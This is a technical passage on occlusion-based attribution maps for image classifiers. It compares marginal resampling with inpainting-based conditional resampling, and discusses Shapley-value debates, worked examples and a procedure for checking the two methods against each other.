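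With the rest of their method fixed, Yi and colleagues still got better results from PatchSampler than from the conditional Gaussian, the patch's mean colour, noise or black. Across 5,000 random ImageNet images, PatchSampler's deletion scores were lower (better) whether the test replaced the removed pixels with grey or with CA-GAN fills.

Replacing PatchSampler with CA-GAN, which produces a single fill, made the deletion scores only slightly worse. The theoretical objection to a single fill is sound, but the lack of variety made little difference on this test. This may be because the surroundings largely determine the contents of an 8 by 8 pixel patch, so one fill represents the alternatives fairly well. The contents of larger regions are harder to infer from their surroundings.

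Averaging over many fills seems to make little difference for small patches. Yi and colleagues used eight draws per patch and reported that two gave almost identical maps. One map took up to 30 minutes on a single graphics card. Eight draws may not be enough for a large region that could contain any of several things. If half the fills give an output of 1 and half give 0, the average of eight has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.18$. More draws reduce this random error, but not the bias from a sampler that favours the wrong fills.

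### Diffusion models

Most recent work fills the region with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images. The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. Diffusion models can produce realistic fills for large regions, and the fills vary with the starting noise.

A common way to inpaint with a diffusion model is to put the known pixels back after every step, so that the new part develops around them. *IS-Diff (2025)* reports that this often leaves the new part inconsistent with the rest of the image and may fail when the hole is large. It instead starts from values drawn from the visible part of the image, assuming that hidden and visible regions have similar statistics. That should help fill in a missing piece of lawn, but the assumption could be a poor one for attribution if the hidden region contained the only dog in the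 image, because the fills would then contain a dog less often than they should.

Many diffusion models also take a text prompt, which changes the distribution they sample from. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2 to find which regions matter when a model answers questions about images. Its prompts list things that should or shouldn't appear so that the correct answer becomes false. The resulting fills show how the model responds when a region contradicts the answer. Because they aren't samples of what the region would normally contain, they can't be used to estimate the conditional score.

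Computing time depends mainly on how many fills a method needs. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that removing objects with Stable Diffusion took about 3 seconds per image when rectangles marked the regions, and 4.5 seconds when a segmentation model traced the outlines. At 3 seconds per fill, a sliding-window map with 462,250 fills would take 16 days. Removing 50 superpixels one at a time, with ten fills each, would take 25 minutes.

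Those times are from 2025, and newer hardware or models that need fewer steps will shorten them. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues expect faster models to cut the time by orders of magnitude, but for now they recommend inpainting for selected cases, such as investigating failures. The fills don't depend on the classifier, so anyone comparing several classifiers on the same image can reuse them.

An inpainter that takes less computation is sometimes enough. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills LIME's superpixels with LaMa, a network that completes the image in a single pass but produces only one fill per mask. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which looks for hidden patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to, uses Stable Diffusion only for high-resolution images because it considers diffusion at low resolution to be extra work with little benefit.

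### How samplers fail

A network that predicts an average typically produces blurry images. If a hidden patch of lawn could contain either plain grass or a football, the average of the two is a faint ball that never occurs in a photograph. The conditional score averages the classifier's outputs over the separate pictures, which can differ greatly from its output on the average picture. Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that their autoencoder worked better when they used its average prediction instead of drawing samples, probably more because the samples were poor than because averaging is a good method.

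A sampler can also produce sharp fills with too little variety, which is easy to miss because every fill looks convincing. CA-GAN and LaMa are the extreme case because they produce only one fill per mask. A diffusion model does the same if the user fixes its random seed and generates a single image.

Restoring the removed object is an error only when the sampler does it more often than the surroundings justify. If a dog's body and ears remain visible, a good conditional sampler should usually complete the face, and the resulting low score is correct. A mask that is slightly too small leaves a rim of the object, from which the inpainter can reconstruct the rest. The score is then correct for that mask, but the user wanted a score for the whole object. *Inpainting Insights* adds a setting that enlarges the masks, which removes such rims but also some pixels outside the superpixel.

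The opposite risk is that the sampler adds something new that the classifier responds to. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues studied a detector that finds harbor seals in drone images of Glacier Bay, Alaska, using 44 test images in which it had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found no seals in 36 of the images. This is good evidence that it relies more on the seals than on their surroundings.

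The detector still reported a seal in the other eight images. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues give these detections a mean confidence of 0.108, which can't be right, because they count only detections with a confidence of 0.40 or more. The figure fits an average over all 44 images, with the 36 without a detection counted as zero, which would mean the eight averaged about 0.59. The detector was still fairly confident, perhaps because of another seal-like shape in the image or something the inpainter added.

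They then used the inpainter to try to replace the seals with boats. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and the detector labelled half of those images as containing seals. In one pair of edits that looked almost the same, one produced no detection and the other produced one with a confidence of 0.45. When they placed the original seals on generated backgrounds, the detector also reported seals among clouds and studio equipment. An attribution map based on such fills would mix the importance of the removed region with the detector's response to the new content.

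The study used one random seed, so it can't separate these effects by averaging across seeds. It compared four inpainters by eye and chose Stable Diffusion, because LaMa and FLUX.1 often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills and SDXL was inconsistent. The removal prompts asked for natural background, so the results show how the detector behaves when the seals are gone, whereas some fills drawn from a true conditional distribution would contain seals.

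### Does the choice of inpainter change the conclusion?

One way to test how good the samples must be is to repeat the analysis with a different inpainter. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) did this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, a study of which objects matter most when people and models describe a scene. They removed objects one at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited images, and measured how much the descriptions changed. People agreed with one another on the most important object in 73 per cent of scenes, whereas the 19 models agreed with people in 57 to 65 per cent. The models also gave more weight to an object's size than people did.

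For the main experiment, they used Nano Banana 2, a recent image generator. They discarded masks that covered more than 30 per cent of the image, because generators tend to invent content when filling large holes, and had two people check whether each object was gone. They then produced all 1,306 images again with MAT, an older inpainter of a different type that sometimes leaves visible traces. The gap between people and models remained, and so did the differences in what people and models gave weight to.

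This test is useful because the two inpainters are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but it only supports conclusions about averages over many scenes. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the two inpainters led to the same ranking of objects within a scene, which someone reading a single attribution map would need to know. Their measure also compares text descriptions, so the result doesn't directly give the error in a classifier's removed-region score.

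They also checked for changes outside the mask, which Nano Banana 2 can introduce. Removing a television from one scene also removed its pink glow from the wall. Across all scenes, removing a larger object was weakly associated with more change outside the mask (a correlation of about 0.17). Only one of the 19 models differed significantly from people in its sensitivity to changes outside the mask, so these changes don't explain why the models gave large objects more weight. But for an occlusion score, even rare changes matter, because the remaining pixels must by definition stay the same. Copying the original pixels back would meet that requirement, but it would leave a pink glow on the wall with no visible source.

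### When the fill itself becomes evidence

A realistic fill can carry information about the class, because the inpainter builds it from the visible pixels. For example, in *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification*, Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers to recognise the artistic style of irregular pieces of wall paintings. One version received the pieces on an empty background, and another also ignored the image patches that contained only background. For a third version, the inpainter LaMa extended each piece to fill the square.

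They then applied an attribution method based on Shapley values to 100 test fragments and measured how much of the positive attribution fell outside the real fragment.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Attribution outside the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty background | 61.1% | 9.6% |
| Background patches ignored | 62.4% | 10.6% |
| LaMa surround | 63.6% | 28.4% |

For the most accurate of the three classifiers, more than a quarter of the positive evidence came from the surround that LaMa generated. LaMa extends the colours and textures of the fragment, so the surround may repeat clues about the style. The accuracy differences come from single training runs and a test set cut from only eight artworks, so they could easily be due to chance. The difference in attribution is larger, although it varied a lot between fragments.

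Here the classifier had learned during training to use the generated pixels, which were part of its normal input. An ordinary classifier that sees inpainted images only during an explanation may react less to them. But the result shows that realistic pixels aren't necessarily neutral. If an inpainter continues a distinctive brushstroke into a removed region, the classifier may become more confident in the style than it was with the original image, making the original region look like evidence against that style.

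### When a poor conditional sampler is worse than marginal resampling

A conditional sampler is worth using only if its own error is smaller than the gap it is meant to remove. Let $q$ be the distribution that the sampler actually draws from. The bound on the gap applies to $q$ as well:

$$|v_q(S) - v_{\text{cond}}(S)| \le (f_{\max} - f_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}\big(q,\ p(x_R \mid x_S)\big).$$

With marginal resampling, the distance depends on how strongly the region and its surroundings are related, and with a conditional sampler it depends on how well the model has learned that relationship. When the relationship is weak, even a sampler that has learned much of it can have a larger distance than marginal resampling.

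For example, the two-pixel classifier from earlier outputs 0.9 when the pixels match and 0.1 when they differ, and they match with probability $a$. Suppose an inpainter always produces the more likely fill, so the pixels always match.

| Agreement $a$ | Correct conditional score | Marginal score | Inpainter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

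When the pixels nearly always agree, the inpainter is off by 0.04 and marginal resampling by 0.36. When they agree only slightly more often than chance, the two errors are swapped. The inpainter's fill is the most likely one in every row, so inspecting the fills wouldn't reveal the difference. A single-fill inpainter is therefore reasonable for a patch of sky but risky for a region that might contain any of several objects.

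A sampler that produces some variety has more room for error. If it makes the pixels match with probability $b$ instead of the correct $a$, its error is $0.8\,|b-a|$, compared with $0.8\,(a-0.5)$ for marginal resampling. Its error is therefore smaller for any $b$ above 0.5 when $a = 0.95$, but only for $b$ between 0.5 and 0.6 when $a = 0.55$.

Experiments on digits have had mixed results. Frye and colleagues found that even an imperfect autoencoder gave scores closer to the true conditional scores than marginal splicing did. Vo and colleagues found that two methods that used the surrounding pixels restored digits less accurately than mean filling when 80 per cent of the pixels were missing. Pixel error isn't the same as error in the score, but this result shows that modelling the dependence can be worse than ignoring it when little of the image remains.

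No comparable measurement exists for photographs. Yi and colleagues compared their sampler with a Gaussian model and with crude fills, but not with marginal patches, which come from other photographs. Those patches at least have real texture, whereas a Gaussian fill has the wrong texture and may disturb a classifier even where its colours match. It isn't obvious whether a marginal patch or a Gaussian fill would have done better on the ptarmigan's background.

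Marginal resampling often makes a region look too important, which may lead someone to investigate an irrelevant one, while an inpainter that restores too much makes a region look unimportant. Suppose a horse detector relies on a photographer's watermark, and the mask leaves the edges of a few letters visible. If the inpainter completes the letters every time, the watermark scores zero and nobody investigates it. The marginal map would be a safer starting point for someone looking for this kind of flaw.

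## Is conditional resampling the right goal?

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced marginal resampling as an approximation to conditional resampling. Measuring its error as the gap between the marginal and conditional scores assumes that the conditional score is the true one. Shapley value researchers disagree about this. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the most commonly used software uses the marginal version.

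Most of the dispute is about tabular data, where a feature is a column such as age or income, and about Shapley values, which are computed by removing many features at once. Some of the arguments also apply to occluding one region of an image, but one of the best known does not.

### What the conditional score estimates

If a classifier's outputs are true class probabilities, its conditional score is $p(c \mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given only the remaining pixels. Frye and colleagues rely on this result, which means that, for an ideal model, a feature receives credit for helping to predict the label.

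This requires the classifier's outputs to be right on average among the images that share the remaining pixels, a condition that real classifiers meet only roughly. Calibration in the usual sense isn't enough. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. If half of all images show dogs, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its conditional score is 0.5 even when the remaining pixels show most of a dog.

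Frye and colleagues tested the interpretation on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. There were so few possible answers that they could draw conditional samples by finding other people who had answered the same way. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values agreed with the conditional values of the original forest, so in this small case conditional resampling recovered what a model could have learned without the missing features.

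The other argument for conditional resampling is that marginal fills test the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with an outlier detector. Each record has 20 features, all noisy copies of the same hidden 0 or 1, except that in outliers the first five copy the opposite value. The detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should give the five largest Shapley values to those five features, but the marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

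The detector may have been working as intended, although Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs. A record spliced from a 0 and a 1 is an outlier, so marginal resampling creates what the explanation is supposed to locate. A classifier that detects doctored photographs would pose the same problem, because every pasted patch is a manipulation.

### How a sensitive feature can score zero

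Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalising any change in its output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

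A network can ignore the entry for sex and still treat men and women differently if other entries reveal a person's sex, such as one that describes the person as a husband. Someone who checked only the marginal value might wrongly conclude that the bias had gone.

Whether the zero is wrong depends on what "using sex" means. The marginal value correctly shows that the new network doesn't respond to the entry. The conditional value shows that knowing a person's sex still helps to predict the network's output. That would also be true of a network that looked only at working hours, if men and women in the data worked different hours, so the conditional value can't establish that the network inferred anyone's sex. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite mistake, in which an auditor requires a model to ignore a feature and a conditional value could wrongly suggest that it didn't.

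A deliberate attack makes a stronger case against marginal resampling. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes how Slack and colleagues altered models that based their predictions entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background. The altered models still did so on realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones, and the sensitive feature's marginal Shapley values were zero. The zero is misleading in either sense, because the model uses the feature whenever it makes a real prediction. An image classifier could in principle be altered in the same way, to behave differently when it detects the edges of pasted patches.

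### Setting an input is an intervention

SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, has a history much like occlusion's. Its developers, Lundberg and Lee, defined the score for missing features with the conditional distribution, then approximated it with marginal draws by assuming the features were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal draws were right and the conditional definition was wrong. In their view, replacing the marginal draws with conditional ones does not improve SHAP.

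Their argument turns on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Seeing people carry umbrellas makes rain more likely, but handing out umbrellas doesn't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(x_S)$ for setting $x_S$. A classifier's inputs cause its output, and when we set some of them, the others have no reason to change. They keep the distribution they had before:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_S)] = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim p(x_R)}\big[f(x_S, x_R)\big].$$

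The right-hand side is the marginal score.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the properties of an object from the numbers that a computer passes to the model. This distinction answers the objection that the parts of a real scene can't vary separately, since a dog's ears come with a dog's face. Anyone can overwrite the numbers in an image file, whatever the dog looks like, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what causes what in the scene.

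It also favours marginal resampling that pastes in whole patches over the kind that draws each pixel separately, because setting the remaining pixels breaks their connection to the removed ones but leaves the connections among the removed pixels intact.

But the causal argument doesn't show that the replacement should be a random patch, since covering the region with grey is also an intervention. Janzing and colleagues want to explain why an output differs from the average output over the data, so the data distribution is a natural source of fills. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a lamp post hid the region needs fills that look like lamp posts.

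### A feature that the model never reads

Their main example has two features that are always equal and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model that reads only the first, $f = x_1$. The scores for the input (1, 1) are as follows.

| Features kept | Conditional score | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ remains and $x_1$ is missing. Conditional resampling then infers $x_1$ from $x_2$, while marginal resampling guesses. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is its average gain over the two orders of adding the features. With conditional scores this is

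$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25,$$

and with marginal scores it is zero. The conditional version gives half the total credit to a feature that the model never reads.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and the marginal values had much smaller errors. These experiments can't settle the dispute, because the errors were measured against a feature's weight times its distance from its mean. For a linear model, that is the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional values could only match it or do worse.

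Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms behind Shapley values. Papers often justify using Shapley values with a theorem that only one way of sharing a payoff satisfies a short list of axioms. But the theorem assumes the payoff of every group of players is known, and a classifier doesn't define a payoff for an incomplete input. Someone has to choose one, and each choice leads to a different Shapley value, which is unique only for that choice.

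Sundararajan and Najmi compare conditional averages, a fixed baseline (for images, a constant fill) and a random baseline, which is marginal resampling. The Dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the payoff. Conditional values satisfy it for the payoffs but not for the model. In the example above, $x_2$ changes the conditional score but never affects $f$. They also fitted a linear model to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional version gave the other seven nonzero values.

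They also object that conditional values don't add up, so the values for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of their separate values. But in their example, they explain each model using only the feature it reads, then explain the sum using both. If the list of features stays the same, the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages, so the values do add up. Their example shows that conditional values depend on which features are on the list, even if the model ignores some of them.

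The same effect appears in health data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths within five years with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional attribution gave it credit and reduced the other features' share.

The objection about sparse data matters most for images. The simplest estimate of a conditional distribution uses only training examples that exactly match the input on the remaining features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique, only the input itself matches, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. In the case of photographs, no other image has exactly the same remaining pixels, so the only available fill is the original region and every occlusion score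 is zero.

Accepting close matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the values changed with how close the matches had to be, and they give no rule for choosing. Training an inpainting network involves the same kind of choice, but the user can't see it. Two careful people can therefore produce different conditional maps of the same classifier, even though they are trying to estimate the same conditional distribution.

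Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the fixed baseline and prove that it is the only method that satisfies Dummy and four other axioms. But with a black baseline, a black cat's pixels get no attribution.

### What changes when only one region is removed

Under both marginal and conditional resampling, ordinary occlusion gives zero attribution to a region the model does not use, so the objection about unused features does not apply to it. Conditional resampling credits an unused feature only when a feature the model uses is also missing. That happens in Shapley values and LIME, but not in ordinary occlusion, where everything outside the region stays in place.

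A sliding window can still give a nonzero score to a pixel that the classifier ignores, because the window also covers pixels that the classifier uses. Both marginal and conditional resampling have this problem, and smaller windows reduce it.

Predictable pixels are different. Suppose pixels A and B are each black or white with equal probability and agree 95 per cent of the time. The classifier uses only A, and outputs 0.9 if A is white and 0.1 if A is black. In our image both pixels are white, so the output is 0.9.

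When we remove A, the average output is 0.50 with marginal fills and 0.86 with conditional ones, the same as in the earlier two-pixel example with 95 per cent agreement. The table gives the drop in output and the Shapley values for each pixel.

| Pixel | Marginal occlusion | Conditional occlusion | Marginal Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (read) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
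| B (ignored) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The classifier uses only pixel A, but A's score under conditional occlusion is a tenth of its score under marginal occlusion. Measured as weight of evidence, A scores 0.55 bits with conditional occlusion and 3.17 bits with marginal. If A and B always agreed, both would score zero under conditional occlusion and the map would be blank. Conditional Shapley values give A credit, but they give B nearly as much.

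Zintgraf and colleagues intend conditional resampling to reduce the scores of pixels that can be predicted from their neighbours, because they regard such pixels as redundant. These pixels are redundant as information about the image, but the classifier may still depend on them. If dust on the lens turned A black, B would still be white and the output would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The marginal map shows this sensitivity, but the conditional map barely does.

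The conditional score can also be larger than the marginal score. The pixels disagree in one image out of 20. If A is white and B is black, conditional fills make A white only 5 per cent of the time, so the average output falls to 0.14 and A scores 5.8 bits, against 3.17 under marginal resampling. The classifier treats A the same way whether the pixels agree or disagree, but A's conditional score is ten times higher when they disagree, because its colour is then surprising.

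Removing a larger region helps. If one window covers both A and B, nothing remains to predict A from, and both methods give 3.17 bits. According to *Detecting conflicting summary statistics in likelihood-free inference* (2020), Zintgraf and colleagues used patches because neighbours predict a single deleted pixel so accurately that its weight of evidence is of little use. Similarly, Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting often lowered the class probability substantially only once it had removed the whole object. But a window that covers both A and B can't show which of them the classifier uses.

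Defenders of conditional resampling can answer that this hardly matters on ordinary images, because a classifier that used pixel B instead of pixel A would give the same output 95 per cent of the time. If the two pixels always agreed, only an unrealistic image could reveal which one a classifier uses.

### The extrapolation objection

Marginal scores reflect what the model does with unrealistic inputs, and ordinary test data reveal little about that. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, works through a simple case. The first feature, $x_1$, follows a normal distribution around zero, and $x_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With simple numbers in place of Rozenfeld's coefficients, the model is

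$$f = x_1 + x_1 x_2,$$

a line whose slope is 1 below zero and 2 above. A decision tree that splits on $x_2$ first can fit the same line as closely as we like wherever data exist.

For the input $x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = 0$, both models output −2. When we remove $x_2$, half the marginal fills set it to 1, which is impossible when $x_1$ is negative. For those fills, the formula extends its steeper line and gives −4. The tree's training data had only positive values of $x_1$ on that branch, so the tree returns the output it learned for the nearest one, about 0. The average outputs are −3 for the formula and −1 for the tree, so the occlusion score of $x_2$ is +1 for the formula and −1 for the tree. Conditional fills always set $x_2$ back to 0, so its score is zero in both models.

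The Shapley values of $x_2$ also disagree, at about +0.30 and −0.90. Rozenfeld adds that another tree could perform equally well without splitting on $x_2$, and then the Shapley value of $x_2$ would be zero. These disagreements are a serious problem for anyone who reads a marginal score as a fact about the data. Someone who wants to understand one particular model can reply that the two models are different functions, so the scores describe a real difference, though one that would never appear when the models are used.

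Rozenfeld rejects conditional values because they treat correlations as causes, and proposes drawing marginal fills only from similar cases. In French motor insurance data covering about 680,000 policies, very young drivers seldom have the low risk rating that most older drivers have. Drawing the fills from drivers of the same age avoided most impossible combinations. It changed the scores for the risk rating considerably, but barely changed those for most other features. The scores no longer included the effect of age itself, and to restore it, Rozenfeld had to assume that age influences the rating and not the reverse.

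The equivalent for photographs would be to fill the occluded parts of a beach scene only from other beach scenes. The fills would then match the scene but not the pixels next to them, so the method would lie between marginal and conditional resampling.

Blöbaum and Minorics, who had defended marginal resampling in 2019, proposed a different compromise with Taufiq in 2023. They still regard setting an input as an intervention, but now argue that an explanation should use only realistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws marginal fills and discards those that produce unrealistic inputs:

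$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_R)\,\mathbb{1}(x_S, x_R)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(x_S, x_R)\big]}, \qquad x_R \sim p(x_R).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a realistic input and 0 otherwise. In practice, a second classifier has to identify which inputs are realistic.

Taufiq and colleagues report that their method, ManifoldShap, resists attacks like Slack's and depends less on correlations than conditional values do. But its scores depend on which combinations of pixels we count as realistic. In the example of pixels A and B, if we count every combination that ever occurs, ManifoldShap keeps all the fills and A's occlusion score stays at 0.40. If we exclude the 5 per cent of images in which the pixels disagree, it keeps only white fills and A scores zero. On photographs, a strict definition of realistic would also reject nearly every pasted patch, leaving few fills to average.

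*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) argues that classifiers often give invalid outputs for altered inputs, and that poor calibration can bias the explanations built on them. Better calibration could make a classifier less overconfident on images with a mismatched patch. But it can't recover a correct answer for such images, because the training data don't determine how probable "airliner" should be for a sky with a square of gravel in it.

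We also can't choose between marginal and conditional resampling by ease of reading alone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions of Shapley values and rated the one computed by drawing every feature separately as the clearest. That version ignores the most dependence, so it produces impossible inputs most often.

### Choosing by the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional resampling is right in general, because the marginal version describes the model and the conditional version describes the data. They tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each borrower could reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal rankings lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ones. This is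 expected, because conditional values give some of the credit to features that the model doesn't use, and resetting those has no effect.

In the second task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would want those included, but a rejected borrower would not want to hear about features the bank's model ignores.

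Other authors assign the two methods to similar purposes. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well features predict the output on real data. Gnasso considers extrapolation a real drawback when the question is which features carry information. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, say that marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data, but this is a fault only if the user wants to know about those statistics.

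For images, marginal resampling suits someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to. A developer who suspects that a horse detector relies on a watermark should use marginal resampling, and should check whether anything in the individual fills caused a high score.

Conditional resampling suits someone who wants to know what information a region adds to the rest of the image. A hospital might ask whether the lower part of a chest X-ray helps detect a disease once doctors have seen the upper part. A low conditional score would suggest the lower part adds little, even if the classifier's output depends heavily on it. But the hospital could rely on that answer only if the classifier's probabilities were accurate and the fills looked like the lower parts of real X-rays with the same upper part.

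## How can one check whether marginal resampling is acceptable?

The gap between marginal and conditional maps depends on the classifier, the images and the size of the removed regions, so results from MNIST or ImageNet may not carry over to another model. The most direct check is to compute both kinds of map for a small set of images and see whether they would lead to different decisions. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues measured 3 seconds per fill for Stable Diffusion. At that speed, filling 50 regions ten times each in 20 images, and then repeating the whole process once, would take about 17 hours, which is too slow for everyday maps but reasonable for a one-off check.

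### Testing the conditional sampler first

A conditional sampler needs its own test because a poor one can be worse than marginal resampling. The usual test is to hide known pixels and compare the sampler's fill with them. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) compares ten diffusion models this way, masking part of each test image and scoring the model's fill against the original pixels. Adding marginal fills to such a test shows how much the surroundings help to predict the region.

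However, squared error penalises random draws for their own variance. Suppose the surroundings explain 40 per cent of a pixel's variance $V$. The best single guess then has an expected squared error of $0.6V$, but a perfect conditional draw has an expected squared error of $1.2V$, because the draw and the true value both vary around that guess. Filling with the mean colour has an error of $V$, so it would appear better than perfect conditional sampling. A fair test compares conditional draws with marginal draws, which have an error of $2V$.

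Samplers can also rank differently under different error measures. In *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026), a study of medical images, two diffusion models had lower mean squared errors on the masked pixels (912 and 880) than Telea's algorithm (1,003), an older method that extends nearby pixel values into the hole. But Telea's algorithm scored higher on structural similarity, which compares local patterns, with 0.96 against 0.83 for both diffusion models. The squared errors also varied so much between images that the ranking by squared error means little.

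Neither measure involves the classifier, whose output gives a more relevant test. Take many images that the sampler wasn't trained on, remove one region from each, and see how well each score predicts the output $f$ on the intact image. Let $\hat v$ be the score from the conditional sampler. The formula used earlier to estimate the gap on digits then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-v_{\text{marg}})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat v)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{marg}}-v_{\text{cond}})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v-v_{\text{cond}})^2\big].$$

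We can measure everything on the left side. The right side is the mean squared gap minus the sampler's mean squared error. If the result is positive, the sampler is closer to the true conditional score than marginal resampling is, and the square root of the result is a lower bound on the typical gap. If it is negative, the sampler is worse than ignoring the dependence. A result near zero is uninformative, because the errors of the two methods may be similarly small or similarly large.

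This test can be tried on the two-pixel classifier with the inpainter that always makes the pixels match. When the pixels agree 95 per cent of the time, the mean squared error is 0.160 for marginal resampling and 0.032 for the inpainter. The difference of 0.128 implies a typical gap of at least 0.358, and the true gap is 0.36. When the pixels agree only 55 per cent of the time, the inpainter's error rises to 0.288 while the error for marginal resampling stays at 0.160, so the test correctly rejects the inpainter.

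The test has three requirements:

- The position and shape of the region must not depend on what it contains.
- The class must be fixed in advance, or the errors averaged over all classes, because choosing the predicted class uses information from the removed pixels.
- With $M$ fills per region, random error adds the variance of the outputs divided by $M$ to each method's squared error, so we have to subtract it.

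With 500 images and ten fills each, the test takes about four hours at 3 seconds per fill.

### Comparing the maps

If the sampler passes, the comparison itself has six steps:

1. Write down the question that the map should answer, and the largest difference in score that wouldn't matter.
2. Pick images at random from those the model will be used on. Analyse any specially chosen images separately.
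3. Divide each image into regions, and use the same regions, class and number of fills for both methods.
4. Compute each map twice, with new fills the second time.
5. Compare the scores, the rankings and the answers to the question in step 1.
6. Repeat the comparison with larger and smaller regions, and with a second conditional sampler of a different type.

The repeated maps show how much of the disagreement between the two methods is noise. Suppose the region rankings correlate at 0.85 between two marginal maps of the same image and at 0.90 between two conditional maps. Even if the methods had identical true rankings, we could expect a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.90} \approx 0.87$ between a marginal and a conditional map, so a measured correlation of 0.80 would be close to full agreement.

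Correlation over all regions can also mislead, because most of a photograph may be background regions that score near zero and whose order is mostly noise. It helps to check separately whether the two methods give the same top five regions.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, use a statistical test that suits this comparison. They randomly flip the sign of the difference between two methods' scores on each image, and repeat this many times. If neither method tends to score higher, the observed average difference should be similar to the averages after flipping. They also warn that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, since there may be too few images to detect one. Marginal resampling should therefore be called acceptable only if the confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely within the tolerance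 from step 1. Each image, rather than each region, should count as an independent observation, because regions of the same image are related.

The result also depends on what we measure. Danese and colleagues compared a grey fill with a blurred one on photographs of defective industrial products. With the blurred fill, the share of positive attribution inside the box around the defect rose from about 0.58 to 0.67, but a measure that uses only the ranking of pixels in and near the defect changed by 0.001. One could therefore ignore the choice of fill when using the map to find the defect's exact outline, but not when assessing how much the background matters.

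### An invented example

Suppose a classifier gives "sailing boat" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph, and its developer suspects it relies on the water and would miss boats on trailers. She decides a drop in probability of less than 0.10 wouldn't worry her. She removes one region at a time and computes each score twice, with 20 fills each time. The numbers are invented.

| Region | Marginal drop, two runs | Conditional drop, two runs | Difference between averages |
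|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Hull | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.19, 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Water | 0.32, 0.24 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Sky | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both methods rank the sail first in both runs. Marginal resampling ranks the water second in one run and the hull second in the other, so 20 fills aren't enough for it to separate the two regions. Conditional resampling ranks the hull well above the water in both runs.

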